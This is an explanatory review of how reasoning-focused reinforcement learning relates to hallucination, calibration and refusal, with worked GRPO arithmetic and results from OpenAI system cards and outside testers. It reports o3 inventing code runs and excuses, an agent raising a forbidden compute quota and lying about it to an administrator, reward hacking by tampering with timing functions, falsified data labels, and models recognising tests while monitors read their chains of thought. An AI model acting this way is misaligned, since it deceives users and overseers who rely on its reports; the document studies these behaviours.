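# Effects of reasoning-focused reinforcement learning on hallucination, calibration and refusal behavior

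## Reasoning-focused reinforcement learning and the behaviors at issue

Reasoning-focused reinforcement learning (reasoning RL) trains a large language model on problems, mostly in mathematics, programming and software tool use, so that it learns to reason at length before it answers. The gains can be large. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) reports that the score of R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, over a single training run.

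Some models trained this way also seem to behave worse in certain respects. In 2025 OpenAI and outside testers reported, between them, that the company's o3 model invented facts more often than its predecessor and claimed actions it had never taken. Other studies found overconfidence or weaker refusal of harmful requests in specific reasoning models. Researchers disagree about the cause and how general the pattern is. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more, but the studies it reviews conflict on whether this holds for models that went through the full sequence of training stages. Much of the dispute depends on which models a study compares and what it counts as an error or a refusal.

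### From base model to reasoning model

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. DeepSeek-V3, the model family behind R1-Zero, was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Next, in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects prompts with good responses and trains the model to imitate those responses. In preference training, the developer then uses comparisons between pairs of responses to push the model toward the kind that people prefer. Reasoning RL is the last stage in the pipeline that *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes as typical. Tülu 3, an openly documented model family built on Meta's Llama 3.1, was trained in this order, and its developers released the intermediate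 models, so outsiders can look for the stage at which a behavior changed.

DeepSeek departed from that order with R1-Zero, applying RL directly to the base model without SFT. R1-Zero solved hard problems, but its reasoning was difficult to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the released model, R1, Guo and colleagues first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples, then ran reasoning RL, and then fine-tuned again on about 800,000 examples. Roughly 600,000 of these were reasoning responses sampled from the model and filtered for correctness; the rest covered writing, factual questions and other general tasks. A second RL stage mixed problems that a program can check with prompts scored by two reward models (models trained to rate responses), one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. This stage ran for 1,700 steps, but the team used the preference-based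 rewards only in the last 400 because they had found that longer use could lead the model to exploit flaws in the reward model. R1 and the ordinary chat model DeepSeek-V3 share a base model but differ in the rest of their training, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of reasoning RL.

A model can also acquire long reasoning without any RL of its own. In distillation, a developer uses supervised learning to train one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. DeepSeek fine-tuned several Qwen and Llama models on the 800,000 examples from R1's pipeline and applied no RL afterward. The 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, while a Qwen base model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with RL for more than 10,000 steps scored 47.0%. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) notes that the Qwen3 and Magistral technical reports also treat distillation as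 the standard way to build the smaller models in a family.

The small reasoning models that researchers can most easily run are often distilled ones. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, for example, was not itself trained with RL, despite having R1 in its name. If it invents facts more often than the Llama model it came from, the cause may be R1's outputs, the choice of examples, or fine-tuning itself. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares a 7-billion-parameter Qwen math model with two models derived from it, one trained with RL and one distilled. It concludes that distillation brought in new reasoning patterns from the teacher, while RL stayed within what the base model could already do. Hu and colleagues review other work that disputes the conclusion about RL, but the conclusion about distillation is enough to make a distilled model a poor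 stand-in for one trained with RL.

### One step of training with a checkable reward

Most reasoning RL is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program computes the reward. In each step of R1-Zero's training, the model wrote 16 responses, called rollouts, to each of 32 questions, for a total of 512. The sampling was random enough that the responses to a question differed. For math problems, a checker compared each rollout's final answer, which the model had to give in a fixed format such as a box, with the reference answer. The reward was 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, the checker ran the code against test cases. The model also received an equally weighted reward for putting its reasoning between designated tags. The algorithm then adjusted the model's weights to make the higher-scoring rollouts more probable and the others less probable.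 The run lasted 10,400 steps.

Apart from its format component, this is an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer. A rollout that reaches 12 through an invented theorem gets a reward of 1, while a careful derivation with a slip in the last line gets 0. Answering "I don't know" also gets 0, which is why some researchers suspect that the method trains models to guess. The method needs tasks whose answers can be checked, so Guo and colleagues left out mathematical proofs, whose correctness is hard to determine. Their reasoning tasks were math questions, programming problems, multiple-choice science questions and logic puzzles, each with a reference answer, a correct option or a set of tests.

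To turn rewards into updates, DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO grades each rollout against the others for the same question. If the rollouts in a group earn rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If 4 of 16 rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, so a false statement in the middle of a rollout that ends correctly is reinforced as strongly as the sound steps around it. To keep the model from changing too much at once, GRPO limits the credit given for a large change in a response's probability and applies a penalty that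 grows as the model drifts from a reference copy. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm, differs mainly in that it compares a response's reward with the prediction of a second trained model, the value model, instead of the group's average.

Dividing by the standard deviation produces larger advantages for questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. If only 1 rollout in 16 is correct, its advantage is about +3.87, more than twice the figure above, whether it succeeded through insight or luck. When all 16 rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. RLVR does not require this way of computing advantages, since it specifies only where the reward comes from. Tülu 3, for example, used RLVR with PPO.

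### The behaviors and their measures

A hallucination is content that a model states as fact even though it is false or unsupported by the model's input or knowledge. Researchers usually test for hallucination by asking the model factual questions with known answers and measuring correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions as shares of all questions. Many papers also report the error rate among attempted answers, which excludes abstentions from the denominator.

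These figures can lead to different conclusions. A model might answer 30 of 100 questions correctly, get 20 wrong and abstain on 50, then after further training answer all 100, with 60 right and 40 wrong. Its errors have doubled as a share of all questions, but they are still 40% of attempted answers. Its accuracy has also doubled, but accuracy alone doesn't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, Guo and colleagues report 20.1% correct for the base model and 30.3% for R1-Zero, which doesn't show how many of R1-Zero's remaining responses were wrong and how many were abstentions.

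A fabricated action is a model's claim to have done something that it did not or could not do. According to its developers, R1 cannot use a calculator or a search engine, so a claim by R1 to have checked a sum on a calculator would be a fabricated action even if the sum were right. Researchers measure the rate of fabricated actions by comparing the model's claims with a record of what it ran or a list of the tools it had. Tool hallucination is a related failure in the tool call itself, in which the model calls a tool that does not exist or uses an irrelevant one as if it could do the job.

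Abstention means declining to give a definite answer because the question has none or the model does not know it. Kirichenko and colleagues count a plain "I don't know", an expression of uncertainty, or a partial answer that points out what is missing. They made some of their test questions by deleting necessary information from ordinary math problems. Their main measure is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained. They also use precision, the share of the model's abstentions that were called for, to catch models that abstain on everything. A second language model judges whether each response is an abstention. It matched human labels on 88% of a sample, so small differences between two models on this test deserve little weight.

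Several papers call abstention "refusal", and Kirichenko and colleagues describe it as a choice to "refuse to answer definitively". In a safety refusal, by contrast, the model declines a request because fulfilling it would cause harm, whether or not the model knows the answer. A drop in "refusals" could therefore mean that a model guesses more often on trivia questions it can't answer or that it fulfills more harmful requests, and readers can only tell which from the test questions. Safety researchers report the harmful-compliance rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model fulfills, and the over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests that it declines. It is easy to lower either rate at the expense of the other.

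Safety refusal rates also depend on whether the test covers a model alone or a model with separate safeguards. When Guo and colleagues attacked R1 with jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training, the model alone rejected 1.9% of them. With DeepSeek's separate risk-control system switched on, the rejection rate was 87.3%. The weights were the same in both tests, so a commercial product's refusal rate may be weak evidence of what RL did to the model inside it.

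Calibration is agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The confidence may be a number the model writes next to its answer, or one that researchers compute from the probabilities it assigns to its output. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses two standard measures, and lower is better on both. It computes expected calibration error (ECE) by sorting answers into ten bins by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

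If a model gives 100 answers, each with 90% confidence, and 60 are correct, its ECE is 0.30, because all the answers fall into one bin, where confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.30. Its Brier score is 0.6 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.9 − 0)², or 0.33. If the model had stated 60% each time, its ECE would be zero, but its Brier score would still be 0.24, because giving every answer the same confidence does not distinguish the correct answers from the wrong ones. A low ECE alone therefore does not make a model's confidence useful.

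### What a causal claim requires

The cleanest way to test whether RL on math problems makes a model invent facts is a matched comparison. Researchers train two copies of the same starting model and vary only one part of the training, such as the subject of the problems or the reward for "I don't know". Different starting models may already differ in knowledge and readiness to abstain before any RL begins. If the data, reward and algorithm all change together, researchers can't tell which change caused a difference in behavior.

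The two copies also need the same amount of training, since further training of any kind can weaken behaviors learned earlier. Matching the number of steps is not enough, because a copy that writes longer responses trains on more tokens, and a copy that already solves all its problems gets advantages of zero and hardly changes. Two runs with identical settings also produce different models, because each model learns from its own random samples. Researchers therefore repeat each run with several random seeds and check that the difference between the conditions exceeds the spread within them.

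Finally, the test has to be outside the training domain. *DeepSeekMath* ran RL only on questions related to two math benchmarks and treated all its other benchmarks as out-of-domain, which is a mild version of such a test. Claims about hallucination or refusal need tests further from math problems, such as questions about people and places or requests for help with a crime.

Evidence from released models usually meets some of these conditions. R1-Zero and its base model differ by one RL run, so any change between them comes from that run. But without a second copy trained equally long on other tasks, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of training on math. Tülu 3's last stage also lacks this control, and it mixed math with instruction-following tasks. Kirichenko and colleagues compare the distilled R1 student with the Llama model it was trained from, which rules out differences in architecture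 and pretraining. However, this comparison measures the effect of imitating R1 rather than the effect of RL on math.

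## What developers and outside testers reported about released models

On April 16, 2025, OpenAI published the system card, a report on safety tests, for two new reasoning models, o3 and the smaller o4-mini. On one of the two sets of factual questions in the tests, o3 hallucinated about twice as often as o1, the company's earlier reasoning model. Outside testers reported that a pre-release version of o3 generated accounts of running programs that it had no means of running.

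### PersonQA and the rise from o1 to o3

PersonQA consists of questions about people, based on publicly available facts. OpenAI (2025) reports that o3 answered 59% of them correctly, up from 47% for o1, but the hallucination rate also rose, from 16% to 33%. For o4-mini, accuracy was 36% and the hallucination rate 48%. o1 and o3 differed much less on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

OpenAI explained o3's result by saying that the model "tends to make more claims overall", so it makes more claims that are accurate and more that are inaccurate. It said more research was needed to understand the cause. It considered o4-mini's result unsurprising because smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more.

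Checking the explanation requires knowing how often each model declined to answer. If the published accuracy and hallucination rates are both shares of all questions, subtracting them from 100% gives that figure. OpenAI's wording is ambiguous, because it describes PersonQA as a measure of accuracy on attempted answers. But if both rates were shares of attempts, they would add up to 100%, and for o1 they add up to 63%. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) also supports reading both as shares of all questions. It lists the shares of correct answers, errors and abstentions on SimpleQA for two models, and the three shares add up to 100%. The first two match the accuracy and hallucination rates for the same models in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

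The table applies this reading to the April 2025 figures. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Test | Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 48% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 51% |
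| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | 80% |

On PersonQA, o3 answered far more often than o1 and was also wrong more often when it answered. OpenAI's explanation accounts for the additional answers but not, by itself, for the higher error rate. That higher rate depends on the assumption that accuracy and hallucination figures share a denominator. If OpenAI instead computed accuracy over attempts and hallucinations over all questions, o3's error rate per attempt would be 41%, lower than o1's 53%. The SimpleQA breakdown makes this unlikely but doesn't rule it out for PersonQA.

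o3's higher error rate per attempt could result from a lower threshold for answering rather than from less knowledge or less accurate recall. Out of every 100 questions, o3 attempted 29 more than o1, with 12 more correct answers and 17 more wrong ones. If o3 did as well as o1 on the questions o1 attempted, it got about 41% of the additional ones right. That is roughly what one would expect from a model with similar knowledge and a lower threshold, since the questions o1 skipped were probably harder. Question-by-question results would show whether o3 also gave wrong answers to some questions that o1 answered correctly.

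The smaller gap on SimpleQA fits this account, because o1 abstained on only 9% of those questions, which left little room for later models to attempt more. The account fits o4-mini less well, which attempted more PersonQA questions than o1 but got fewer right. OpenAI's remark about size explains o4-mini's lack of knowledge, but not why a model with less knowledge would abstain less often.

### Invented actions in a pre-release o3

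In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), the nonprofit AI research lab Transluce reported that the model described running code, often in detail. The testers had given it no tools, so it could not run code.

In one conversation, a user asked o3 for a random prime number. o3 gave a number and, when the user questioned it, claimed to have checked it with a Python library and displayed what it presented as the program's output. The number was divisible by 3. When told this, o3 attributed the error to mistyping, then said that it had generated a real prime but lost it in a clipboard glitch. It added that it could not recover the original because it had already closed the interpreter. o3 had never run any code, and it did not say so in any of these replies.

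To see whether this was an isolated case, the team generated more than 1,000 conversations. Human testers wrote the user's messages in some, and AI agents instructed to probe for the behavior wrote them in others. The team then searched the transcripts with Docent, Transluce's software for finding patterns in large collections of model output. In 71 transcripts, o3 claimed to have run code on its own laptop, outside ChatGPT, and to have copied the results into its answer.

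The 71 transcripts show that the prime-number conversation was not an isolated case. They are weak evidence of how often ordinary users would meet such a claim, since the agents were looking for it. Transluce also found weaker signs of the same behavior in o1 and o3-mini, and found that OpenAI's reasoning models falsely claimed to use a code tool more often than its GPT-series models did. These comparisons are more informative, and suggest that the cause is something the reasoning models have in common, though not necessarily the reward.

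OpenAI later gave a similar description in GPT-5's system card, stating that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions, reported finishing tasks it had not finished, or fabricated prior experiences.

Other outside testers found o3 and o4-mini misreporting things they had done. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave an agent 100 computing credits for a job that needed more and told it not to change the quota. According to OpenAI's summary of the findings, the agent raised the quota to 500, later told an administrator that it had stayed within the limit, and made up another explanation for its success. This false report covered up a broken rule, unlike the claim about the imaginary laptop, which covered up nothing the user had forbidden. Apollo's tests strongly nudge the model toward a goal. On its measures of scheming, o3 and o4-mini scored lower than o1, so the newer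 models were not worse on every kind of dishonesty.

### Explanations for the invented actions

Transluce offered several hypotheses, two of them specific to reasoning models. One is that outcome-based training gives no reward for admitting ignorance. A model trained to answer even when it doesn't know could learn to add a claim that it ran code, because a check of only the final result would not penalize that claim.

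The other hypothesis is that the model makes up excuses because it no longer has access to its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's reasoning models write a long chain of thought before each reply, and the system drops it before the next turn. When a user asks how the model got a number, the context contains the number but not the steps that produced it. The model can then either state that the steps are unavailable or generate a plausible account of them. This would explain the excuses better than the first false claim, which often comes in the same turn as the reasoning. Researchers could easily test the hypothesis by leaving the earlier reasoning in place and counting whether the excuses become rarer.

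Some commentators instead thought that o3 improvises in the way a pretrained text predictor does. One of their examples was o3's habit of saying that it had spent "a weekend" or "an afternoon" reading documents that it had processed in seconds. Users would not believe such a claim, and believing it would hardly make them more satisfied with the answer. But a person given the same task might say it truthfully, and details like these are common in the human text used in pretraining. On this view, o3 fills in the details of a helpful human expert because its later training has not firmly established that it isn't one.

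The improvisation reading is weaker for claims that could benefit the model. Users and graders may trust an answer more if it comes with a report of a successful test. Defenders of the reward explanation argued that the claims look like what a model would learn from successfully exploiting language-model graders. They also pointed to o3's record of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by tampering with the test instead of doing the task. OpenAI reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, detected reward hacking attempts in roughly 1% of o3's task attempts. When asked to speed up a graphics-chip operation, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by replacing the timing functions.

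That record shows that o3 could exploit a flawed score, but not that it learned to make up stories about laptops in the same way. OpenAI says a model may pick up some deception from deceptive text during pretraining, and may also learn during RL to be overconfident or to "trick" fallible graders, because successful attempts earn a high reward.

The two explanations are compatible. Pretraining could supply the human-sounding story, and heavy RL on checkable tasks could weaken earlier training in how an AI assistant should describe itself. At least one proponent of the improvisation reading suspected something like this. The explanations still differ on when the behavior should appear. If it is only a leftover from pretraining, models from before the RL stage should show it at least as much when given the same chat format. If RL rewards teach it, the claims should become more common over the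 RL run, especially on tasks where the grader cannot check what the model did.

### GPT-5 on factual questions

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 as a system of several models. In this system, gpt-5-thinking succeeded o3, gpt-5-thinking-mini succeeded o4-mini, and gpt-5-main, which answers without long reasoning, succeeded GPT-4o. The next table gives OpenAI's results on SimpleQA without web access, again with the last two columns calculated.

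| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 42% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 46% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | 74% |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 7% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% | 54% |

The largest change is in the small models. For every 100 questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini left 51 more unanswered than o4-mini, with 2 fewer correct answers and 49 fewer wrong ones. If the two models have learned roughly the same facts, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained almost entirely on questions it would otherwise have answered wrongly. OpenAI uses this pair to argue that scoring by accuracy alone rewards guessing, since o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy. The comparison also undercuts the idea that o4-mini's errors followed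 from its size. OpenAI trained both models to reason through RL, and gpt-5-thinking-mini has no more factual knowledge as measured by accuracy, yet it abstains on half the questions.

However, a model that often abstains can still be unreliable. The smallest model in the table, gpt-5-thinking-nano, left 58% of the questions unanswered and still got about three-quarters of the rest wrong.

For the full-sized models, the improvement on SimpleQA was modest, with gpt-5-thinking's error rate 6 points below o3's and its accuracy nearly the same. The difference was much larger on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with browsing enabled. A language model with web access identified and checked the factual claims in each response. *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the GPT-5 release, shows that 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were incorrect,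 compared with 12.7% of o3's. The share of responses with at least one major error was 4.8% for gpt-5-thinking and 22.0% for o3. Human reviewers agreed with the grader on only 75% of the claims they checked, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap between the models is wide.

In the same chart, GPT-4o, which does no long reasoning, made incorrect claims at a rate of 12.9%, practically the same as o3. A slightly larger share of o3's responses contained a major error (22.0% against 20.6%), but o3 also made more correct claims per response (7.7 against 6.8). On SimpleQA, o3 made fewer errors than GPT-4o. The alarming comparison from April was between o3 and o1, and most of the difference disappears when o3 is compared with GPT-4o instead. This is evidence against the simple claim that reasoning models invent more facts than ordinary ones, but it doesn't rule out that reasoning RL increases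 hallucination, because GPT-4o and o3 differ in many other ways.

OpenAI also asked models for long answers about people, places and concepts, using prompts from two public benchmarks, LongFact and FActScore. It found that gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, both with and without browsing. o3 itself graded the answers by listing the claims in each one and looking them up.

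### Training GPT-5 to admit failure

OpenAI also tried to stop its models from claiming to have done work they hadn't. During training, it gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. Some were coding tasks that lacked the necessary network or hardware access. In others, the search tool was disabled or returned error codes. In the rest, OpenAI had removed something the request depended on, such as the image a question was about.

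OpenAI then compared gpt-5-thinking with o3 in four kinds of test. The share of responses classified as deceptive fell from 47% for o3 to 17% for gpt-5-thinking in coding tasks, from 61% to 11% in browsing tasks with broken tools, and from 87% to 9% on questions about charts that OpenAI had removed. On AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues' collection of unanswerable and underspecified questions, gpt-5-thinking abstained on 53% of the questions that called for abstention, compared with 44% for o3.

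On the first three tests, which closely resemble the training tasks, the failure rate fell by between 64% and 90%. On AbstentionBench, which OpenAI adopted from outside researchers, missed abstentions fell by only 16%, from 56% to 47%. The comparison is rough because the scores measure somewhat different things, but it suggests that the model learned to recognize missing tools and images much better than unanswerable questions in general.

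gpt-5-thinking invented actions less often than o3, apparently because its training included tasks that rewarded admitting failure. This suggests that the problem lies in what is rewarded rather than in RL itself, since if long RL training were enough to cause the behavior, gpt-5-thinking should have been at least as prone to it as o3. The evidence is indirect because OpenAI did not publish a version of gpt-5-thinking trained identically but without those tasks. Even if the tasks did reduce the behavior, that would not establish its original cause, because such training could suppress a habit left over from pretraining as well as one learned through RL.

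OpenAI ran a monitor over the chains of thought in a large set of conversations representative of real use. The monitor flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses as deceptive and about 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. On an internal set of labeled conversations, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases. The 81% figure depends on how common deception is in the labeled set, so it may not hold for ordinary traffic. The flags covered both minor and serious cases. gpt-5-thinking did worse than o3 in one category, deciding not to cite sources despite an instruction to do so, though often there was no relevant source to cite.

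AI Digest, a group outside OpenAI, watched models from several companies work as agents with access to email. Its *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes Anthropic's Claude models promoting a game with fictional testimonials from teachers and made-up user numbers. GPT-5 also invented endorsements in the seven emails it sent. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a reasoning model, sent seven emails, all truthful. Seven emails are too few to rank the models, but invented claims of success were clearly not limited to o3 or to OpenAI.

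### Later models, up to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's later reports can't be used to track a hallucination rate from o1 onward, because the tests keep changing. This is partly because old tests become too easy for new models and partly because testers discover new problems. For example, when OpenAI ran the GPT-5 deception tests on GPT-5.4 Thinking, it added two deceptive behaviors it had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking: asking for unnecessary confirmations and using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations.

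Updates don't always lower the error rate. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares two versions of GPT-5 on SimpleQA, labeled August 15 and October 3. Accuracy fell from 46% to 44%, and the hallucination rate rose from 49% to 52%. Since two versions of the same model can differ by three points, a difference of that size between different models may not mean much.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in nearly all the relevant tests. OpenAI tested for hallucination using ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). Astra made substantially fewer errors on these conversations and was less likely to repeat the flagged error. This selection somewhat favors the newer model, because a new model that was equally accurate overall but made different errors would tend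 to look better on conversations where an earlier model had failed.

OpenAI tested its models on coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty and counted false reports of completed actions, tool access, verification and work still in progress. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading reports at four times the rate of Astra, the flagship model that directly followed it. In another test, the task called for a web search but the search tool was unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention this in its final message ten times as often as Astra, even though OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on broken tools a year earlier. OpenAI ran both tests without the standard instructions that it gives the models in its own products to discourage such behavior.

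A larger test used 54,218 past tasks from OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. For each task, OpenAI kept the earlier conversation fixed, had each model produce the final turn with simulated tools, and used a monitor to classify the result. The monitor flagged 13.6% of Astra's turns and 19.5% of GPT-5.6 Sol's for low-severity misbehavior, which OpenAI says includes overstated confidence and overclaimed success. Flags related to deception and concealed uncertainty were among those that were less common for Astra. Serious flags were rare, with 34 for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

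By OpenAI's measurements, the higher rates of 2025 did not persist, but two findings from the same card weaken the evidence for the latest improvement. First, the monitor in the Codex test judged the models by their chains of thought, and OpenAI found that Astra's are less likely to contain incriminating information than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the drop in flags could therefore come from reasoning that reveals less. Second, Astra showed signs of recognizing a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model expressed suspicion of being tested, the gap in serious flags remained.

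Apollo Research was more guarded in its conclusion, considering the low rates of misbehavior weak evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. It had only three days to test a near-final version of Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When questioned afterward, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims to a human or withheld a correction. At the highest reasoning setting, about half of Astra's samples included statements that it was being tested.

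### Why successive models cannot isolate the cause

The comparison that drew attention to o3 was with o1, another reasoning model. OpenAI trained both with large-scale RL on chains of thought, so the rise in hallucination on PersonQA cannot show what happens when a developer adds reasoning RL to a model that had none. At most, it could show the effect of more RL or a different kind of RL, and only if the models were otherwise alike. OpenAI has not disclosed enough to establish that they were. It describes the training data only as a mix of public internet text, material from partners, and information from users, human trainers and researchers. It doesn't list the RL tasks, say how it scored them, or state whether the models share a base model.

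Tool use is one plausible difference. OpenAI presents o3 and o4-mini as models that search the web and run Python while reasoning, but PersonQA and Transluce's conversations tested them without tools. A model that learned to look up facts such as birthdays may never have learned how to respond when it has no way to look them up. That would be an effect of the training tasks, but a different one from learning to guess because training rewards guessing.

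Later releases are no easier to interpret. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) attributes Astra's better alignment to changes ranging from pretraining data composition to RL grading. Any of these changes could have reduced the model's false reports. Its greater capability could have too, since a model that completes more tasks has fewer failures to misreport.

Scores for the same model name can differ between system cards because OpenAI takes its comparison figures from the latest versions of its live models. Between the April and August 2025 system cards, o3's accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 49% to 54% and its hallucination rate fell from 51% to 46%. That 5-point drop is almost as large as the 6-point gap in hallucination rate between o3 and gpt-5-thinking.

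## Why a right-or-wrong reward could teach guessing

Outsiders can't check whether o3's rewards favored guessing, because those rewards are undisclosed. Whether a known reward favors guessing depends only on how it scores right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Under the usual outcome reward, a model that guesses scores better than one that admits ignorance. Most RLVR problems are about math and code, so linking this incentive to false statements about people or places takes further evidence.

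### The incentive to guess

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and everything else, including "I don't know", scores 0. If the model's guess has probability p of being right, guessing scores p on average and abstaining scores 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proves the general result that, under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. This is because some response must be correct, so at least one guess has a positive chance of being right.

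Under a right-or-wrong reward, guessing scores higher on average than abstaining, even when the chance of being right is tiny. A model that knows nothing about the birthdays of 1,000 people and guesses a date for each will be right about 3 times and wrong about 997 times, but it will still score higher than a model that abstains on all 1,000.

The paper is mainly about benchmarks. Nine of the ten popular ones it reviews grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, a language model grades responses on a scale, and "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination. The paper argues that guessing persists because developers optimize their models for such tests. Grading affects a model more directly in RLVR, where the score is used to update the weights. But the paper includes no RL experiments, and Santosh Vempala of Georgia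 Tech, who wrote it with three OpenAI researchers, called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk.

The paper traces the origin of hallucinations to pretraining, not RL. If 20% of the birthdays in the pretraining data appear exactly once, a base model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays. This bound assumes that the facts follow no pattern and that the model's probabilities are roughly calibrated. On this account, a right-or-wrong reward preserves or strengthens a tendency that existed before RL.

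### Penalizing wrong answers

A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points and an abstention still earns 0, the expected reward for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so answering pays only if the model's chance of being right exceeds t. A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75%, and a penalty of 9 at 90%. (The paper gives 2 as the penalty for 75%, but by its own formula a penalty of 2 sets the threshold at two-thirds.)

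Rewarding abstention has the same effect, because only the differences between the rewards matter. A reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.75 for "I don't know" and 0 for an error also sets the threshold at 75%.

OpenAI proposes that benchmarks state the threshold in the instructions for each question. Otherwise, a cautious model will do best under some penalties and a bold one under others. When the threshold is stated, a single model can do best under all penalties by answering exactly when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold. Testers can check whether a model does this by comparing its error rates across thresholds, without asking it for a numerical confidence.

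The formula assumes that the model can estimate its chance of being right on each question. It also describes the best policy under the reward, and training may not reach that policy. Several groups have trained models with rewards for abstaining or for accurate stated confidence, and their results are better evidence of what such rewards do in practice.

### What GRPO does with a lucky guess

GRPO turns this incentive into updates by comparing rollouts for the same question. If a model abstains in seven of eight rollouts on a hard question and makes a lucky guess in the other, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The correct guess gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each abstention gets about −0.38, so the update makes guessing more likely and abstaining less likely.

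If the other seven rollouts had been wrong guesses, they would also have received −0.38 each, so the reward does not favor a wrong guess over an abstention within a group. Over many groups, training favors guessing over abstaining because a guess sometimes earns the reward and an abstention never does.

A group with no correct rollout pushes the model neither toward guessing nor away from it, and this is the usual outcome for facts the model doesn't know. If the model guesses a birthday at random in all eight rollouts, only about 2% of groups will contain a correct answer, compared with about 34% if each guess has a 1-in-20 chance of being right. The pressure to guess therefore comes mostly from questions the model can sometimes get right.

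An error penalty can make training encourage abstentions instead of discouraging them. In a group with one correct answer, three wrong answers and four abstentions, a penalty of 3 per wrong answer gives the correct answer about +1.26, each wrong answer −1.26 and each abstention +0.63. Without the penalty, abstentions and wrong answers would each get −0.38.

These calculations cover only the questions used in training. RLVR mostly uses problems with known answers, on which a model may rarely abstain, and a group of sampled responses with no abstentions doesn't directly train the model against abstaining. If math training makes a model stop saying "I don't know" about questions it never trained on, the change must come from generalization. This could happen because the model uses the same weights for both kinds of question, but the calculations don't show that it does.

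### Faulty steps behind correct answers

An outcome reward could also encourage false statements because it does not depend on how the model reached its answer. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) examined 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly and R1 did not. They attributed most of R1's errors to incorrect reasoning steps and suggested that the outcome reward may be responsible because it gives no feedback on those steps.

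The sample fits this hypothesis but doesn't test it. Each question offered two candidate answers, and a model that reasons at length before choosing the wrong one will usually have made a faulty step. The hypothesis is about faulty reasoning that was rewarded during training for reaching a correct answer, and the sample contains no such cases. R1 and V3 also differ in more than their RL training.

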